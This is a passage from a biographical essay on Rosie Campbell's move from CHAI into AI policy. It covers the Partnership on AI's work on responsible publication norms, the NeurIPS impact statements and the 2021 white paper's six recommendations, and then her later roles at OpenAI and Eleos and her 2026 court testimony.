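Campbell's third suggestion was AI policy, which she thought would be key to getting technical solutions "implemented and adhered to". Piper makes a stronger case for the same work, arguing that even if researchers knew how to build AI safely, the world's safety would still depend on the least cautious developer. Piper found "shockingly little" policy planning or international collaboration to deal with that problem.

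## From the research center to AI policy

In 2019 Campbell moved into AI policy, leaving CHAI for the Partnership on AI. There she worked on whether to publish AI research that other people could misuse, a question that had divided researchers.

### When she left

No source gives the exact date she left CHAI. The last record of her as assistant director is an undated CHAI news item about her San Francisco meetup talk. The item appears beside news of a prize that Russell received in January 2019. Martin Fukui had her old post by December 2019, so she left sometime between the two.

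Campbell recalls staying "a couple of years", which suggests that she left in the later part of 2019. Two years from October 2017, when she left the BBC, would end in October 2019, and two years from a start in 2018 would end after Fukui had taken over. She could have held the post for between about one year and 26 months.

Campbell continued to advise CHAI on strategy and operations. She says so in a biography from her first years at OpenAI, and the Foresight Institute used the same text for her 2022 fellowship. The biography may overstate how long the advising lasted, because the sentence is identical to the one in her earlier forum profile and she may have copied it without updating it.

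### Openness and misuse

The Partnership, which publishes non-binding recommendations, was a much broader organization than CHAI. By the end of 2019 it had more than 100 members in 13 countries, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020). Members included Google, Facebook, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International, as well as Campbell's two previous employers, the BBC and CHAI, and her next one, OpenAI.

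Campbell was first a program lead there, interested in "responsible publication norms for high-stakes research". By January 2021 she led the program on safety-critical AI. That month she gave a public talk for Skeptics in the Pub Online, *Too dangerous to publish?* (2021), about publication norms. It drew on cybersecurity and biosecurity, which had faced the same problem earlier.

Open publication lets other researchers check a result and build on it, but it also gives the result to anyone who wants to do harm with it. A technique for swapping faces in video can help a film studio with digital effects or help someone make fake pornography of a real person.

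In February 2019, probably while Campbell was still at CHAI, OpenAI made researchers confront the question of whether to publish all AI research. It declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. As Towards Data Science's *Should all AI research be published?* explains, OpenAI was worried about malicious use and also thought the field needed to experiment with more careful ways of publishing. It released a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model in November. A staged release gives people time to look for misuse of a weaker system before they have to deal with a stronger one. Many researchers disliked the decision because they were used to sharing their results by default.

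A lab that holds back also has to worry about what other labs will do. Campbell lists public goods and coordination problems among her interests on her personal site, *Hi! I'm Rosie*. In the Knowledge Distillation interview, she compared AI companies to airlines. Each airline can save money by cutting corners on safety, but a crash frightens passengers away from all of them.

The publication problem has a similar structure. Suppose two labs have discovered the same way to fake a person's voice. Publishing brings 3 points of credit, which the labs split if both publish. Each lab also cares about the public, and counts the harm as a loss of 4 once anyone has published. With these invented numbers, one lab's results look like this:

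| | The other lab holds back | The other lab publishes |
|---|---|---|
| This lab holds back | 0 | −4 |
| This lab publishes | −1 | −2.5 |

A lab should hold back if the other lab does, but if the other lab publishes, the harm happens anyway and the first may as well publish too and get some credit. So two well-meaning labs can both publish because neither trusts the other to wait. A shared norm helps by giving each lab a reason to expect the other to wait.

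With 5 points of credit, being the only lab to publish is now worth 1, so each lab does better by publishing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. A norm is therefore not enough, and someone has to penalize publishing. Conferences and journals can do that because researchers need publications to get jobs, tenure and grants.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

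In 2020 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, began requiring authors to add a statement about the broader impacts of their work, both good and bad.

Authors understood the request in different ways. The US National Science Foundation uses "broader impacts" to mean the benefits of research, so some wrote about benefits. Others wrote only about harms, and some thought the phrase also covered research ethics. The organizers introduced a checklist for 2021 that used the plainer term "negative societal impacts".

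Campbell helped run a day-long workshop on these questions at the 2020 conference. Campbell (2021) explains in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* that the organizers chose panels for most of the day because social media had not been a good place for "productive disagreement". The workshop had six panels and 15 accepted papers. Campbell chaired the panel on ethics in peer review and another on language models. Speakers on the language models panel included Miles Brundage of OpenAI, who later became a close colleague. Russell was one of her four co-organizers and gave the closing remarks, so she was still working with the head of CHAI about a year or more after Fukui replaced her.

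### Six recommendations

The main product of this work was Partnership on AI's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published in May 2021. Its acknowledgments credit Campbell with leading the project and the writing, which is clearer than any credit on record from her time at CHAI. They also thank Russell for feedback.

Campbell and her colleagues had spent two years consulting researchers and found little agreement. Some thought the consequences of their work were none of their business. Others felt responsible but didn't know what to do. Many shared the goal of beneficial AI but disagreed about how to balance openness against possible harm.

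The white paper has two recommendations for each of three groups.

For individual researchers:

1. Say in each paper what is new, why you did the work, what might follow from it and how much computing it took.
2. Make conversations about harmful consequences a normal part of research, for instance by holding a seminar on your own project.

For people who lead research:

3. Ask about consequences early, when a project is still an idea and is easier to change.
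4. Praise researchers who point out risks, so that they don't fear losing money or publications by speaking up.

For conferences and journals:

5. Have peer reviewers judge how thoughtfully authors have considered the consequences, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature.
6. Set up a separate review, with experts from several disciplines, for papers that might be too risky to publish in full.

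The requested figures on computing power help other scientists reproduce the work and estimate its environmental impact. Less obviously, they also show who else could build a similar system. Most criminals could not afford one that needs a very large budget, at least for a while.

Keeping the last two recommendations separate gives authors less reason to hide risks. If a conference rejected papers according to the dangers their authors admitted, an honest author would be worse off than one who kept quiet, and authors would soon disclose fewer dangers. Under the Partnership's plan, ordinary reviewers reward a frank discussion of risks, while a separate panel looks for risks itself instead of relying on the author's list. The panel could still find a way to publish risky work, such as removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to people the panel has vetted.

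Campbell and her colleagues also recommended that authors write more about consequences when their contribution is larger. For a small advance, a short statement citing someone else's discussion may be enough, so reviewers don't have to read nearly the same paragraph about surveillance in hundreds of papers. But a small improvement can make an already harmful technology practical. Campbell and her colleagues saw this problem and left such cases to the separate review.

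Researchers could object that this would narrow science. Much useful technology came from basic research that had no obvious application at the time, and a reviewer who asks about consequences may push people toward safe, plainly beneficial projects. Someone could also misjudge a harmless paper and hold it up. The Partnership on AI replies that for most research the responsible choice is to publish as widely as possible, so that society gets the benefits and other people can find and fix the harms. It reserves redaction and staged release for the rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of openness.

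The reply is sensible, but it depends on people agreeing about which cases are the rare ones, and the white paper concedes that they don't. Its tentative list of higher-risk work includes anything that enables "the impersonation of humans or human capabilities". That now describes most language models, so a panel that used the list would have a great many cases to review.

The plan also has less influence over companies than over academics. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on its own website, so no conference reviewer could have stopped the release. For research released that way, the Partnership could only ask authors to volunteer the same information.

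Campbell stayed involved after she left. She and ten co-authors wrote *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They called for experiments with different kinds of ethics review and for studies of their effects, which suggests that there was still little evidence on what worked.

### Did CHAI lead her into policy?

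Campbell does not say in any available source whether her work at CHAI turned her toward policy, or give another reason for the move. In the Knowledge Distillation interview she says only that she "transitioned" to the Partnership.

There is some evidence that CHAI influenced Campbell's move into AI policy. While she still worked there, she told the Future of Life Institute that policy would be key to getting technical solutions adopted. She also says she learned a lot about AI safety at CHAI, which she joined from broadcasting.

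Campbell probably helped organize CHAI's workshops, and her work at the Partnership was similar in that she brought together people from companies, universities and campaign groups. At the Partnership, though, she also chaired discussions and wrote up the results. Her later work with Russell is weaker evidence of why she left, because it shows only that they stayed on good terms.

Campbell's move to policy may also have had causes that predate CHAI. While still in Britain, she had co-founded Manchester Futurists to discuss the social effects of technology, and effective altruism had already led her to AI safety and to a careers adviser. She writes in her Roots of Progress Institute profile that she left engineering in 2017 "to focus on positively shaping the trajectory of AI". A policy job fits that aim at least as well as an operations job. But she wrote this years later, when she worked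 in policy, and people tend to remember their early motives as closer to what they ended up doing than they really were.

She may have moved because an interesting problem had just appeared and an organization wanted someone to work on it. OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 made publication an active dispute in early 2019, and she changed jobs that year. The Partnership was running events on the subject from about the same time. Her account of what she learned also fits this explanation, since she says she got to know the policy landscape at the Partnership, not CHAI.

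Campbell's time at CHAI probably did more to qualify her for the move than to make her want it. A BBC engineer with an interest in futurism would have been an unlikely choice to lead a program on safety-critical AI. About two years at Russell's center gave her knowledge of the field, contacts and a relevant job title. It is impossible to tell whether she would have found another way in, though the BBC was a member of the Partnership.

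### OpenAI and Eleos

Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021, when it had about 200 employees. She first worked on the safety of its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. She wrote rules for users, set up monitoring and helped prepare the company to respond to incidents. Just under a year and a half later she moved to policy research, where she studied dangerous capabilities, AI agents and the possible moral status of AI systems. By her own account, she was on the policy research team and led a smaller group within it called Policy Frontiers. Press reports describe her role more loosely. Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* calls her a "safety researcher", and the local news site Piedmont Exedra places her on a "Readiness Team". She left in late 2024, after Brundage resigned and OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, because she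 saw no place in the company for the work she wanted to do.

Some of Campbell's current work at Eleos AI Research resembles her job at CHAI. In 2026 she offered to mentor fellows who would organize events, improve Eleos's internal processes and handle its communications. MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* lists a possible workshop for lawyers on AI welfare and the relaunch of a working group on digital minds. Eleos wants "competent generalists" who can manage a project and deal with groups that want different things. AI welfare is a small, new field, as AI safety was when she joined CHAI, but she now has a say in the policy work as well as the operations.

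Elon Musk's lawyers called both Campbell and Russell to testify in May 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Russell appeared as an expert on AI and spoke of a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). He was not there to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies. Campbell described the company from the inside, saying it had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. Piedmont Exedra reports that under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products needed computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission."
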